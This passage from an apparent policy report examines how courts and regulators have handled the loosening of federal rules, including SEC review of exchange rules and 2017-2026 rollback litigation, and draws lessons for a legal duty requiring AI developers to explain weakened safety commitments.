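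These figures are weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than they look. SROs withdrew another 274 of the 2021 proposals, almost one in five, and some probably did so because they expected the SEC to reject them. SEC staff also commonly ask an exchange to clarify a proposal and resubmit it. A private body that knows what its regulator will accept won't often propose anything else, so few rejections could mean that the review is working well or that it barely exists. *Susquehanna* is better evidence, because the SEC mostly repeated what OCC had told it even though people were actively fighting the proposal.

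The filings can also be formulaic. Tierney describes "copycat" proposals, in which exchanges reuse one another's text, and thinks there may be too many filings for even firms with money at stake to read. SRO notices in the Federal Register have outnumbered the SEC's own by two or three to one since 2008. Publishing reasons does little good if readers can't find the important ones among hundreds of fee changes.

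The SEC estimates that an SRO spends 34 hours preparing an average proposal and 129 hours preparing a novel or complex one. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Stock Exchanges* (2026), the paperwork takes all SROs together 92,876 hours a year, about the time of 46 full-time employees. Delay may matter more than the paperwork. After *Susquehanna*, Davis Polk's *D.C. Circuit Raises the Bar on SEC Review of SRO Rule Filings* (2017) warned that closer review could slow the process further and encourage more challenges. Exchanges also compete with private trading venues that can change how they operate without the SEC's approval. If a law covered only some AI developers, those developers would have the same grievance.

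### What AI regulation would need

The SEC and FERC can review private rules because Congress gave them a standard to apply. For example, the Exchange Act requires that a clearing agency's rules protect investors and not burden competition unnecessarily. No law sets a comparable standard for specific AI safeguards. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, a regulator could have asked whether the company's reasons made sense, but not whether testing every six months was often enough, because no law said what the tests had to achieve. A statute could require developers to test often enough to detect a dangerous capability before it reaches the public. The regulator could then ask how much models typically improve in six months and whether the tests would catch a dangerous capability in time.

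A national stock exchange must also register with the SEC, and brokers must join a self-regulatory organization to do business with the public. An exchange needs approval for a rule change because it may be unable to enforce an unapproved rule against its members, whereas a developer can stop running a test without anyone's cooperation. To give a regulator the same power over developers, a law would have to make the old commitment binding until the regulator approved the change. It would also have to cover every developer above some size, including those that had promised very little. Whether such a law would be constitutional or wise is a separate question.

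An AI regulator would probably get less help from opponents of a change than the SEC got in *Susquehanna*, but it would have far fewer filings to read. If the 12 developers with published frameworks each made five changes a year, the number Anthropic made in the first seven months of 2026, the regulator would receive 60 proposals, about 4% of what the SEC received in 2021. Preparing them at 129 hours each would take 7,740 hours, the work of about four full-time employees across the whole industry, though running the tests behind them would cost much more. The regulator would struggle to hire people who can judge those tests, because the developers want to hire the same people. Outside auditors could supply some of that expertise, but they would have no power to refuse a change.

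## How federal rollbacks fared in court from 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, courts have ruled on hundreds of changes to federal policy, many of which loosened rules. The first Trump administration lost about three-quarters of the cases in the best-known count, far more than agencies usually lose. However, judges faulted its reasons in fewer than half of the rulings against it, and most major rules never reached a court.

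### The first Trump administration

The Institute for Policy Integrity, a research group at New York University, tracked lawsuits over changes that federal agencies made. *Tired of Winning*, by its litigation director (Davis Noll 2021), analyzed 278 cases over new rules, repeals, delays and guidance that ended by January 20, 2021. It excluded suits over independent agencies' actions, executive orders that took effect on their own, and individual immigration decisions, as well as suits that courts dismissed without deciding whether the agency had followed the law.

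The administration won 65 of the 278 cases, or 23%. Earlier studies had put the usual win rate for agencies at about 70%. The administration won an even smaller share of the 79 cases about loosening rules.

| Cases counted | Wins | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65 of 278 | 23% |
| All except those where the agency withdrew its action | 65 of about 250 | 26% |
| Loosenings only | 13 of 79 | 16% |
| Decided by judges whom Republican presidents appointed | 40 of 89 | 45% |
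| Decided by judges whom Democratic presidents appointed | 24 of 151 | 16% |
| At least one judge whom Trump appointed | 23 of 46 | 50% |

The institute's public tracker combines parallel lawsuits over the same action, but the result is almost identical. Brookings reports the tracker's total as 58 successes and 200 failures. According to the institute's introduction, which the *Trump Executive Actions Tracker* reproduces, counting later reversals on appeal would have left 57 successes and 188 failures, still a 23% success rate. The institute also discloses there that it filed briefs in several of the cases.

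Some observers blamed the losses on inexperienced officials who rushed out rollbacks in 2017. Rules that only delayed other rules had a 6% success rate. Matthew Leopold, formerly EPA's top lawyer, replied that agencies had little guidance on whether some of those early moves were legal (Bloomberg 2021). But agencies' overall win rate did not rise as they gained experience. It was 25% in the spring of 2019 and 23% at the end of the term.

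### Why the 23% misleads

The government's win rate in court can't be applied to all its rules, because people sue over the rules they dislike most and think they can defeat. In October 2018, Brookings found that the Trump administration had won only one of 19 resolved challenges, but most of its significant deregulatory actions, of which there were at least 143, had not produced a ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Environmental Record Marked by Big Losses, Undecided Cases* reports that the Interior Department claimed an 80% success rate by counting actions that nobody had challenged.

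A better method is to start with all the rules and see which ones people challenged. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, does this for 1,870 major rules from 1996 to the end of Trump's first term. (A major rule is roughly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more.) Opponents challenged only 397. The share challenged rose from 17% under President Clinton to 28% under Trump, and it was 76% for EPA's rules.

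Courts fully upheld 49% of the challenged rules that they ruled on. The rate was 63% for Clinton's rules and 31% for Trump's. This comparison is fairer than 70% against 23% because it uses the same method for both presidents, though the gap is still large. But if 28% of Trump's major rules faced a challenge and courts fully upheld 31% of those, then courts ruled even partly against at most about 19% of all his major rules.

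Davis Noll's decision to count withdrawn policies as losses is also debatable. Earlier studies relied on published opinions and so left these cases out. An agency that withdraws a policy after a lawsuit may have expected to lose, or it may have changed its mind for other reasons. When EPA ended a policy of relaxed enforcement during the COVID-19 pandemic, its general counsel said the decision "had nothing to do with" the lawsuit over the policy. Counting withdrawals makes little difference to the total, as the table shows, though it matters more for the early delays. E&E News' *Legal defeats pile up for Trump rollbacks* describes 12 climate cases from 2017 and 2018. Five ended in rulings against the administration, and another five ended after the administration dropped the delay.

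Which judges heard the cases explains part of the administration's low win rate. Challengers can often choose where to sue, and Democratic appointees decided 151 of the 240 cases in Davis Noll's comparison. If each party's appointees had heard half the cases and ruled for the administration at the same rates, it would have won about 30% of them instead of about 27%. Even if Republican appointees had heard every case, it would have won only 45%.

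Judges who favor their own party's rules would produce a wide gap between the parties' appointees under any one president, but little or no gap across an equal number of presidents from each party. This could explain why Dimenstein and colleagues, whose figures cover two presidents from each party, found no overall difference.

### How many losses were about reasons

Davis Noll found that courts ruled against agencies 117 times for misreading a statute or exceeding their powers, 78 times for inadequate explanation, and 26 times for skipping notice and comment. Some rulings gave more than one ground. Inadequate explanation was a ground in about 42% of the rulings against the administration.

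A better explanation can't save a policy that the statute forbids. Of the roughly 186 policies that lost in court, 117 had a statutory defect, so better reasons could have saved at most about 70. Judges were about as strict about reasons as about the law, with agencies winning 29% of the disputes over explanation and 30% of those over statutes.

Slightly more than a quarter of the explanation losses concerned costs and benefits. In 2017, for example, the Bureau of Land Management postponed the deadlines for companies to comply with a rule. A judge in California found the postponement arbitrary because the bureau had not considered both the costs and the benefits of delay. This mistake is easy to make when loosening a rule because companies know what they will save, while the agency has to work out what the public will lose.

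The tally of court cases also leaves out rollbacks that agencies never finished. In 2015 EPA limited smoke from new wood heaters, estimating net benefits of $3 billion to $7 billion. The Trump administration twice proposed to delay parts of the rule but never adopted a rollback. Davis Noll argues that EPA would have had to admit that loosening the rule would do more harm than good, which it could hardly have justified. EPA may have had other reasons for leaving the rule in place, but if she is right, the duty to explain prevented a rollback without a court ruling.

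### The Biden years

President Biden's agencies did better than Trump's but did not return to the older rates. By early 2025 courts had fully upheld about 40% of the Biden rules they had ruled on, compared with just under a third for Trump's first term. Counting court opinions instead of rules, the two administrations are almost level at about 45%. Trump's challenged rules more often faced lawsuits in several courts, and a rule upheld in one but not another does not count as fully upheld.

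Biden's opponents also chose their courts. Almost 40% of challenges to his major rules began in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, or in a trial court there. So a low success rate is not unique to one president or to loosening rules.

Biden's agencies also lost cases over repeals meant to make rules stricter. EPA had long allowed polluters a defense if an emergency caused them to exceed their limits. It rescinded the defense in 2023, arguing that the Clean Air Act made it unlawful. In an opinion by Rao (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that this legal argument could not support the repeal. EPA had relied only on its reading of the law, so it had no policy reasons to support the repeal instead.

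The old 70% win rate is also a poor standard for recent years because many of the studies behind it predate the end of *Chevron* deference in 2024. The Center for Progressive Reform examined 91 later decisions and found that agencies have won less often since then.

### The second Trump administration

Bayles (2026), in *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals*, reviewed more than 400 lawsuits and found that the second Trump administration lost almost twice as often as it won in its first year. It did better on appeal. A former Justice Department official quoted in Fox News' *Trump vows to end weaponization during visit to the DOJ* counted 133 rulings from 2025 that higher courts had suspended or overturned. Above the Law (2026) puts the administration's Supreme Court success rate at 84%, mostly because of emergency orders, which usually decide what happens during a case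 rather than who finally wins.

These figures cover every kind of lawsuit, so they are weak evidence of how rollbacks fared. Legal Planet's *A Trump Rollback Hits a Roadblock* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the administration had repealed fairly few of Biden's environmental rules and had relied more on methods such as weaker enforcement.

Judges have continued to reject poorly explained changes. The Internal Revenue Service had let developers of wind and solar projects qualify for tax credits by showing that they had already spent 5% of a project's cost. In 2025 it issued a notice removing that option for most projects. A federal judge in Washington cancelled the notice in June 2026, in a case about whether the agency's reasoning was adequate (Federal Tax Procedure, 2026).

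The administration has also made the bolder argument that agencies never had the power to make certain rules, rather than that the evidence does not justify them. Legal Planet (2025) suggests that it prefers this argument partly because it wants to dismantle regulation permanently. A later administration can restore a rule that was repealed for policy reasons by giving better reasons, but if a court accepts that a statute forbids the rule, no administration can restore it unless Congress changes the law. Officials who want a lasting repeal therefore have a motive to avoid justifying it with evidence.

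### The endangerment finding

The largest test of this strategy concerns climate change. In 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding gave the agency the legal basis for limiting vehicle emissions and supported later climate rules. EPA repealed the finding in February 2026, arguing mainly that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change, and also that such limits would be futile.

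The challengers sued in the D.C. Circuit within days. In their July 29 motion, quoted by Menton (2026) in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, they object to how EPA supported the futility argument. The proposal had relied on a draft report by a group of climate skeptics, which a federal court found had violated transparency laws. EPA said the final repeal did not rely on that report and substituted a new analysis. The challengers say the methods and data behind the new analysis had never been public. The cement companies had made a similar complaint about EPA's dust tests.

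The challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could redo the analysis. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, calls the objection trivial and suspects them of trying to delay the case. A long delay could let a new president reverse the repeal in 2029 before the Supreme Court rules on it. Menton is right that timing matters a great deal, but the challengers don't benefit from every delay, because the repeal remains in force meanwhile. In May they had also asked the court to suspend the repeal, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026).

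By mid-August the D.C. Circuit had not scheduled written arguments on whether EPA's repeal of the endangerment finding was lawful, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). If EPA wins on the meaning of the Clean Air Act, the judges may never need to decide whether its analysis of futility was sound.

### Rollbacks that survived

Some rollbacks survived because agencies kept them narrow and explained them. In 2019 the Fifth Circuit let EPA postpone part of a 2015 rule on wastewater from power plants. The judges approved of how EPA had revised "a small portion" of the rule after a "transparent, careful and targeted study" (quoted by Davis Noll). Most of the administration's other delays lacked a comparable study.

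In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld another rule from Trump's first term, on permits for industrial plants. Under the New Source Review program, a plant may need a permit and stricter pollution controls before it makes a change that significantly increases emissions. The rule lets a plant count decreases as well as increases at the first stage of calculating the increase (Liskow, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s NSR “Project Emissions Accounting” Rule*, 2026).

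Suppose the threshold is 40 tons a year, and a project adds 50 tons at a new boiler but cuts 20 at an old one. If the plant counts only the increase, it exceeds the threshold and the review continues. If it counts both, the net increase is 30 tons and the review ends at the first stage. Counting both is sensible if the cut happens and belongs to the same project, but a plant could claim a future cut that never comes, or an unrelated one. At the hearing in May, Judge Brad Garcia pressed the lawyers on how closely the cut had to be related, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Probes Accountability in EPA Air Pollution Accounting Rule* (2026).

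The D.C. Circuit held that EPA's project emissions accounting rule did not violate the Clean Air Act and was not arbitrary (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*). It rejected the challenge to the whole rule, but people can still challenge how EPA applies it to a particular plant (jmaiden, *DC Circuit Upholds Project Emissions Accounting*). The Biden administration proposed narrowing the rule in 2024 but never finalized the change, and the case went ahead only after Trump's EPA withdrew the proposal (ALL4).

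### What losing cost

An agency that loses one of these cases mainly loses time. It pays no fine, and its officials keep their jobs. Davis Noll found that the first Trump administration appealed only 38% of its losses in lower courts. By March 2021, the government had won only 12% of those appeals. Nearly half were still undecided, and the Biden administration, which had taken over by then, could drop them.

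Delay hurts an administration because its term is fixed. If it issues a rollback 18 months after taking office and loses in court 18 months later, it has one year left. An economically significant rule takes about two and a half years on average, so the agency can't finish a second attempt before the term ends unless it can reuse most of its earlier work. An AI developer has no such deadline and could lose, write a better explanation and try again as often as it liked. A duty on developers would therefore need some other consequence for a bad explanation.

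Losing in court also reduces what a rollback achieves, though official figures may not reflect this. The first Trump administration claimed $198.6 billion in savings from deregulation by the end of 2020, but Brookings notes that this total included savings from rollbacks that courts had cancelled. For 2026, American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* counts $1.1 trillion in savings from 18 deregulatory rules, at least one of which, the endangerment repeal, is still in court.

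Companies may benefit from a rollback even if the agency eventually loses in court. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) points out that many recent changes take effect before a court can review them, and that a later ruling can't undo everything that happened in between. For example, a company that got an extra year to install pollution controls has already saved money by the time the court rules. One legal fight lasted nearly ten years before a federal court, in March 2026, threw out changes that had weakened protections for endangered species, according to E&E News' *Judge nixes Trump changes to Endangered Species Act regs* (2026).

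### What agencies do after a loss

*To the Chevron Station* (1990), by Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, examined what agencies did after appeals courts sent decisions back to them in the 1980s. It reported that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of the cases, while the agency mostly kept its position in the rest. William Jordan's later study was more encouraging for agencies, finding that they nearly always saved at least part of a rule.

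Both studies suggest that an agency can often repair its reasons if it still wants the policy. But Schuck and Elliott included many kinds of decisions besides rules, and neither study was specifically about rollbacks. No one seems to have counted how many failed rollbacks from Trump's first term agencies reissued with better reasons, or measured how long the old rules lasted in the meantime.

Outcomes varied from case to case. The citizenship question never reached the 2020 census, and DHS failed to end DACA before Trump left office. EPA repealed the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon emissions from power plants, but the D.C. Circuit struck down the repeal on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's term, holding that EPA had misread the Clean Air Act. In 2022 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that the plan itself had exceeded EPA's powers, so the plan was never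 reinstated.

### Whether a court can cancel a rule for everyone

How long an old rule lasts also depends on whether the court vacates the rollback or only sends it back to the agency for better reasons. Judges usually consider how serious the agency's mistake was and how much disruption vacating the rollback would cause.

Leaving a flawed rule in place can protect the public when that rule is stricter than the alternative. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit agreed with Texas and other states that EPA had wrongly set some of their limits on air pollution that drifts across state lines. The court kept the rule in force while EPA corrected those limits, as *Appeals Court Keeps the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule in Place* (2015) describes. When an agency loosens a rule, the same remedy lets it keep the weaker version it failed to justify.

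A court's choice of remedy also affects the statistics. Dimenstein and colleagues found that courts fully upheld 36% of EPA's challenged major rules, or 62% if one also counts mixed results in which the court sent the rule back but left it in force.

Courts may lose the power to vacate agency rules. In October 2026 the Trump administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges cancel a rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. The government argues that the Act's instruction to "set aside" unlawful action covers only the parties who sued.

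The Biden administration's solicitor general made the same argument to the Supreme Court in 2022, and Chief Justice Roberts called it "fairly radical", according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2024 that administration also asked the justices to limit orders that suspend a rule for everyone during a lawsuit, according to WilmerHale's *United States Asks The Supreme Court To End “Universal” Preliminary Relief* (2024). Administrations of both parties dislike having a single trial judge block their policies nationwide, especially when the challengers picked the judge.

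Lower courts have continued to grant broad relief since *Trump v. CASA* restricted nationwide injunctions in 2025. JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition* reports that a federal court in Maine blocked a health department program even for people outside the lawsuit. The court reasoned that *CASA* had left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act allows such relief.

A ruling for the government would probably hurt challenges to loosened rules more than challenges to stricter ones. A company that objects to a strict rule needs only an exemption for itself. Someone who lives near a factory is not covered by the rule and needs the court to change what the factory must do. Relief limited to the parties might not help that person, and without a remedy that would help, the person might not be able to sue. Members of the public would have the same problem with an AI developer's safeguards.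 A law that lets them challenge a loosening should therefore state that a successful challenge restores the old safeguard for everyone.

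## How agencies have loosened rules without giving reasons

An agency that expects to lose an argument about its reasons can try to avoid the argument by postponing a rule instead of repealing it, no longer enforcing it, or asking a court to cancel it. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes such tactics involving all three branches of government. Of the nine routes below, courts have almost closed one, narrowed three and left five largely open. AI developers could use close equivalents of most of them, so a duty that covered only edits to the text of a safety framework would be easy to avoid.

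### Postponing the rule

In 2016 EPA gave oil and gas companies until June 3, 2017, to survey their sites for methane leaks. Two days after that deadline, the agency, by then led by Scott Pruitt, published a 90-day suspension of the requirement that it said had begun on June 2. It soon proposed to extend the suspension for two years.

The Clean Air Act lets EPA pause a rule for three months while reconsidering it, but only if someone has an important objection they could not have raised during the comment period. In *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017), the D.C. Circuit found that the companies objecting to EPA's methane rule had been able to raise their objections in time. EPA had even written some of their comments into the final rule, according to Jenner & Block's *U.S. EPA’s Stay of Methane Rule May Have Hit a “Speed Bump”* (2017). EPA also claimed an inherent power to pause any rule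 briefly, but the court said that agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. The court cancelled the pause four weeks after EPA published it.

Judge Janice Rogers Brown dissented, arguing that EPA was still reconsidering the rule and that a pause did not force anyone to do anything. The majority replied that forgiving a debt has legal consequences, just as incurring one does. EPA could still change the rule through the ordinary procedure.

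A developer that promises stronger security by June and then moves the date to December goes six months without the promised safeguard. A postponement should therefore count as a loosening under any duty to explain, and the developer should have to justify it before the original date passes.

### Skipping comment for "good cause"

An agency may skip public comment if it has good cause to find that comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". In *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, a White House memorandum of April 9, 2025, President Trump told agencies to use this exception to repeal "facially unlawful" rules immediately. He reasoned that enforcing an unlawful rule harms the public, and that comments are pointless when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal.

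The memorandum listed ten Supreme Court decisions for agencies to check their rules against, including *Ohio v. EPA*, in which the Court faulted an agency over its answers to comments. For each repeal, an agency had to give only a brief statement of why the exception applied. But an agency that flagged a rule as possibly unlawful and then kept it had to send the White House a one-page explanation. Agencies had until April 21 to submit their lists of suspect rules, according to *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (Clark, 2025).

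The Department of Energy went furthest. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* reports that, on the President's orders, the department repealed a rule on showerheads without taking public comment. The rule had applied the federal limit on water flow to a whole fixture, regardless of how many nozzles it had. In May the department also eliminated a rule governing loans to minority-owned businesses, citing the 2023 decision that ended race-based university admissions. At other agencies, Bloomberg Government found only scattered, unconnected cases.

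In the administration's first six months, six science agencies issued 182 of roughly 600 final rules without public comment, according to a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group. That share, about 30%, is not unusual. The Government Accountability Office estimated that agencies published no proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules from 2003 to 2010. Most such rules are routine, so the total is a poor measure of how many important protections agencies removed this way.

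Courts read the exception narrowly. As Just Security explains, they accept that comment is "unnecessary" only for routine changes with little effect on industry or the public, and a presidential order does not meet that standard. The President's argument is sound if the Supreme Court has already struck down an identical rule, but much weaker if it is debatable whether the rule conflicts with a ruling. Commenters could help to answer, for example, how a ruling on university admissions applies to a loan program. The Regulatory Review's *The Unsettling of Notice and Comment* warns that if agencies find rules unlawful too readily, the memorandum could amount to a presidential power to force repeals.

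But a court can enforce the limits only if somebody sues, and few people care enough about showerhead rules to do so. Under a duty on AI developers, an outside panel should decide whether to shorten consultation, as in the 65-day timetable, and a developer's certainty that it is right should not count as a reason for shortening it.

### Asking a court to cancel the rule

If a rule is already being challenged in court when a new administration takes office, the agency can stop defending it and ask the court to strike it down, instead of proposing a repeal and taking public comments. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes this as a pattern under the second Trump administration.

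In 2024, EPA lowered the annual limit on fine soot in outdoor air from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to 9. Industry groups and 25 states sued. After the judges heard the case, the new administration asked them to wait, saying it intended to write a replacement rule. In November 2025, it instead asked them to cancel the limit and called any future rulemaking "irrelevant". Mitchell Williams' *Clean Air Act US Court of Appeals Addresses EPA Motion for Vacatur* reports that the administration wanted a decision before February 7, 2026, EPA's deadline for designating which areas exceeded the new limit.

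Winning in court would have let EPA avoid explaining why it disagreed with its independent scientific committee, which had unanimously concluded that the old limit of 12 should be lowered. The Clean Air Act would have required that explanation if EPA had proposed to go back to 12. In court, EPA argued only that its predecessors had exceeded their powers by not reviewing all the science, and had wrongly ignored costs.

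In June 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously refused to cancel the limit in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The court held that the Act requires a "thorough review" every five years but lets EPA make a narrower revision sooner, and that earlier rulings barred EPA from considering costs. Other states and health groups had joined the case to defend the limit, so the judges still heard both sides after EPA changed its position.

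EPA has nevertheless gained some time. It missed the February deadline, and a court has ordered it to designate the areas by February 6, 2027, according to *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Coleman, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the states' case. The ruling may also help EPA weaken the limit properly, because an early revision no longer needs a full review of the science, as a lawyer at Bracewell (2026) pointed out. EPA would still have to justify the weaker limit with evidence.

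The Energy Department had more success with a similar request. Its 2023 efficiency standards would in effect end the sale of "non-condensing" gas furnaces, which waste more heat but can use an ordinary chimney. The law forbids standards that remove products with distinct "performance characteristics" from the market, and the gas industry argued that being able to use a chimney is one. The D.C. Circuit upheld the standards in 2025, and the industry appealed. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, Sauer, McArthur and colleagues (2026) told the Supreme Court that the government now agreed with the industry and was considering a new rulemaking.

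On June 8, 2026, the Supreme Court threw out the D.C. Circuit's judgment in *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* and told that court to reconsider the case "in light of the position asserted by the Solicitor General". Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs*, reports that the industry welcomed the order as protection from an unlawful regulation. But the order did not cancel the efficiency standards, and the D.C. Circuit may uphold them again.

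A difference in timing helps reconcile the orders. In the soot case, the appeals court had considered the government's new position and found it wrong. In the furnace case, the appeals court had ruled before the government announced its new position, and the Supreme Court often sends a case back for that reason. The department also had more to gain than EPA from a ruling that its standards were unlawful from the start. Its anti-backsliding clause could prevent it from lowering the furnace standards by rulemaking, however good its reasons, but such a ruling might avoid that restriction.

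A developer could similarly weaken a safety commitment by settling a legal claim. Suppose a customer claims that a misuse filter breaches their contract, and the developer, which already wanted to drop the filter, agrees to remove it. The duty to explain weakened commitments should cover that agreement, and if the case goes to court, someone else should be allowed to defend the filter.

### Saying that the law leaves no choice

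In the soot case, EPA also argued that it had no legal power to keep the rule. If an agency is right about that, it doesn't have to show that a repeal is good policy. The administration relied mainly on the same kind of argument when it repealed the endangerment finding.

Judges limit this argument by deciding for themselves what a statute means. Since the end of *Chevron* deference, they no longer defer to an agency's reading, even when that reading would reduce the agency's own powers. Relying on this argument alone is also risky, as EPA found when a court struck down its repeal of the emergency defense for polluters.

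However, the *Chenery* rule against late reasons does not apply to questions about what a statute means, as the D.C. Circuit has long held and noted in the soot case. This exception is sensible, since judges have to get the law right no matter who raises a point. But it gives agencies another motive to present a policy choice as legally required.

Developers will sometimes have real legal constraints. A privacy law might prevent a company from storing the conversations it searches for signs of weapons research. The company should have to identify the provision and explain why a narrower change, such as storing only the conversations its filter flagged, would not comply. It should also say whether it would have kept the safeguard if the law had allowed it.

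### Reading the old rule differently

The Labor Department changed its position twice on whether mortgage loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. In 2006 it said they were not. In 2010 it withdrew that opinion and said they generally were, without first seeking public comment. Lenders sued. At the time, the D.C. Circuit required agencies to seek comment before significantly changing a settled interpretation of their own regulations.

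The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that an agency must use the same procedure to change a rule as to make it. Since the Administrative Procedure Act does not require an agency to take comments when it issues an interpretation, it does not require comments when the agency changes one. The judges in the methane case relied on the same principle to stop EPA, because the methane rule had gone through comment. The Court added that an agency must still give good reasons for a new interpretation, including when people have relied on the old one.

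An agency's interpretation of a statute can matter as much as the rule. In January 2021 the Energy Department decided that non-condensing technology was a protected "performance characteristic" of furnaces, which prevented it from setting the stricter standards. By the end of that year, under a new president, it had reexamined the record and decided the opposite. The statute had not changed, but the new interpretation allowed the department to set the stricter standards in 2023.

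In *Perez*, the Court took some comfort in knowing that agency interpretations lack the force of law, so a judge can disagree with them. Safety frameworks lack that check, so a developer should have to publish each interpretation it adopts, such as what counts as "significant help" to a weapons maker or how many failed tests amount to passing a threshold. Readers could then tell when a later interpretation allows more.

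### Not enforcing the rule

Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions, and the agency refused. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Justice Rehnquist wrote that an agency, like a prosecutor, has to decide where its limited staff can do the most good, and that an agency that declines to act isn't using its power against anyone.

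The Court left some exceptions. A statute can specify when the agency must act, and judges might intervene if an agency's policy of non-enforcement were so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. Challengers rarely prove that. An agency can therefore leave a rule in place and let companies know that it has other priorities, without explaining why the rule is no longer needed. Companies that rely on this take some risk, because a later administration may enforce the rule again.

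Rehnquist's reasons don't suit a developer that stops following its own framework, because the developer promised to run a test and knows whether it ran it, while an agency has to choose which of thousands of strangers to investigate. A duty to explain should count a failure to apply a commitment as a loosening even if the text stays the same. It could ignore brief failures, such as a filter that crashes for an hour, by counting only those that last more than a week or happen repeatedly.

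Under *Chaney*, if a statute provides only that the regulator "may" act when a developer fails to explain a change, the regulator can ignore every violation. The statute should require the regulator to investigate certain failures, or let other people bring a case.

### Exempting particular plants

The Clean Air Act lets the President exempt a plant from limits on toxic pollution for up to two years at a time, if he determines that the technology to meet them is not available and that the exemption serves national security. In March 2025 EPA invited companies to ask for exemptions by email. In April President Trump exempted dozens of coal-fired power plants from EPA's 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants. He exempted chemical plants and other facilities in July.

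In his proclamation for the coal plants, Trump said briefly that the required technology did not yet exist in a commercially viable form. In 2024, EPA had concluded that most coal plants already met the new limit on the particles that carry toxic metals. If EPA had relaxed the limits by rulemaking, it would have had to address that finding.

Environmental groups have sued, but they can't rely on the argument that the exemptions are poorly explained. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so arbitrary-and-capricious review does not apply to his decisions. Challengers can argue that he went beyond the statute, though courts are reluctant to second-guess a decision that Congress left to him. For now, then, the President can grant these exemptions without giving reasons that would survive arbitrary-and-capricious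 review.

A developer could keep a filter in its framework but switch it off for its largest customers. Some waivers are sensible, and a framework may already describe which trusted users can bypass a filter. The duty to explain should cover waivers outside those published terms. Waivers should also be assessed together, since 30 small ones can remove most of a safeguard. A developer that must keep a customer's name confidential could publish the number of waivers and the reasons for them.

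### Repeal by Congress

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent rule by a simple majority in each house, and senators cannot filibuster the resolution. The President has to sign it, so Congress mostly does this just after the White House has changed parties. In the resolution, Congress declares only that it disapproves of the rule and that the rule has no effect. The agency may not issue another rule "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law authorizing it.

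Congress first used this power in March 2001 against a rule on workplace injuries from lifting and repetitive movement. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had worked on the rule for about ten years and issued it four months earlier. Congress repealed it within days of taking it up, and the agency has never issued another rule on these injuries.

The Act bars courts from reviewing what Congress does under it. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit also rejected a constitutional challenge to Congress's repeal of a rule that protected bears and wolves in Alaska's wildlife refuges. Agencies have to explain themselves largely because nobody elected them. Voters can remove members of Congress, so there is good reason to be more lenient with Congress.

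If a federal agency required AI developers to explain weakened safety commitments, Congress could cancel that requirement in the same way and prevent the agency from replacing it. A requirement in a statute would be safer, because repealing it would take an ordinary law. Within a company, the closest equivalent to Congress is a board, parent company or buyer that overrules the people who run the safety framework. None of them is accountable to the public, so the requirement should apply no matter who decides to weaken a commitment.

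### Cutting the staff who apply the rule

Legal Planet lists budget cuts among the unconventional techniques the second Trump administration has used against environmental regulation. Cuts can also weaken workplace rules. In April 2025 the government moved to lay off most of the staff of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which certifies respirators and screens coal miners for lung disease. A few days later, the mine safety agency cited that restructuring as one reason for postponing enforcement of a stricter limit on silica dust in coal mines.

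A miner sued over the layoffs, and in May 2025 a federal judge in West Virginia ordered the government to restore the institute's respiratory health division. The miner could point to specific services that the law required the institute to provide. Most challengers can't, and the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that judges may order an agency to take a particular required step, but not to run a program well. In July 2025 the Court let the administration continue planning large layoffs across the government, without ruling on any agency's plan.

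AI developers reorganize often. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, less than a year after promising to spend a fifth of the computing power it had then secured on work to control highly capable AI. A law could require developers to state the staff and computing power each commitment needs, and to report when they no longer have them. It shouldn't bar reorganizations, since a smaller team with better tools may do the same work.

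### Wording that covers each route

A drafter could define a loosening as any decision or failure to act that lets the developer do less than its published framework requires, and then list the less obvious cases.

| Route | Courts' response | What a duty on developers should say |
|---|---|---|
| Delay or suspension | Mostly closed | Postponing a commitment, or missing its date, is a loosening |
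| Repeal without comment | Narrowed | Only an outside panel may shorten consultation, and only in an emergency |
| Asking a court to cancel the rule | Narrowed | A settlement that drops a safeguard is a loosening, and others may defend the safeguard |
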